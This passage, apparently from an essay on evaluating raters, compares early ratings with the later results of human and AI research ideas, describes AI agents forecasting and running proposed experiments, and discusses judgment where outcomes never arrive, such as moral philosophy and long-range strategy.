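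The early ratings also seemed to be a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between early and later overall ratings was 0.16 for human ideas (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 0.6) and −0.09 for AI ideas (about −0.5 to 0.3). These intervals are wide because there were so few ideas, so the early ratings could have been moderately useful.

The final measure was still an expert rating, so this check depends partly on opinion. The effectiveness scores depend on it least, because they reflect whether the method beat its rivals in an experiment. *IdeaScientist* (2026) raises another problem: carrying out an idea tests the researcher's skill as well as the idea. In Si and colleagues' study, researchers spent 113 hours on the average human idea and 94 on the average AI idea. This may explain some of the gap, although reviewers rated the quality of the computer code equally.

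#### Letting AI systems run every experiment

AI agents now make such tests much easier to run. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models read seven recent papers and propose 415 small experiments, in sets of five. For each experiment, the model set a threshold that the result had to pass and estimated the chance that it would. It also ranked the five experiments in each set by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415, including the lowest-ranked ones.

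The forecasts were somewhat informative, with an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often other experiments had passed. The rankings were less impressive. A model's first choice was the most valuable of the five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first was the most valuable about as often. AI auditors judged which experiment was most valuable after seeing the results, so the rankings can be checked only against another opinion, while the forecasts can be checked against whether the experiments passed.

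Even a forecast with a clear outcome can mislead if its threshold is arbitrary. Four of the proposals tested the same hypothesis, and AI reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

### When no outcome will arrive

In moral philosophy, waiting for outcomes usually doesn't help. If a government introduced the housing quotas, people could later count how many households had to move and how mixed the districts became. But no result would show whether free choice should have come before equality, or settle how good the critique was.

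Long-range strategy has outcomes, but they may come decades too late to help anyone choose between raters. They can also be hard to interpret. If experts warn of a disaster, governments act and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been mistaken or it may have worked. Nobody can check what would have happened without the warning.

A partial substitute is to test the parts of an argument that can be checked soon. Suppose a strategist argues that AI companies will never accept outside inspections. Raters could forecast how many companies will agree to one in the next year. Accurate forecasts would be a reason to trust their judgment about that premise, but a weaker reason to trust their judgment about whether inspections would make the world safer in 2060.

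Raters can also state in advance what would change their minds. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applies this to research ideas by asking models to include the result that would refute their proposal. A philosopher who gives the housing critique 0.2 because its point is too obvious could agree to raise the score if the argument's author admits forgetting about free choice. Someone can then ask the author. Agreeing to a condition in advance makes it harder for the rater to invent a new defence of the score later, though a rater can still choose a condition that will never be met.

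Where neither is possible, an assessor can look at how raters did on related questions that do have answers, such as whether an argument is logically valid. But doing well on these questions, or at spotting planted flaws, is a poor guide to how well a philosopher weighs free choice against equality. Paying raters to predict each other's answers doesn't help with this either, because they are still predicting opinions.
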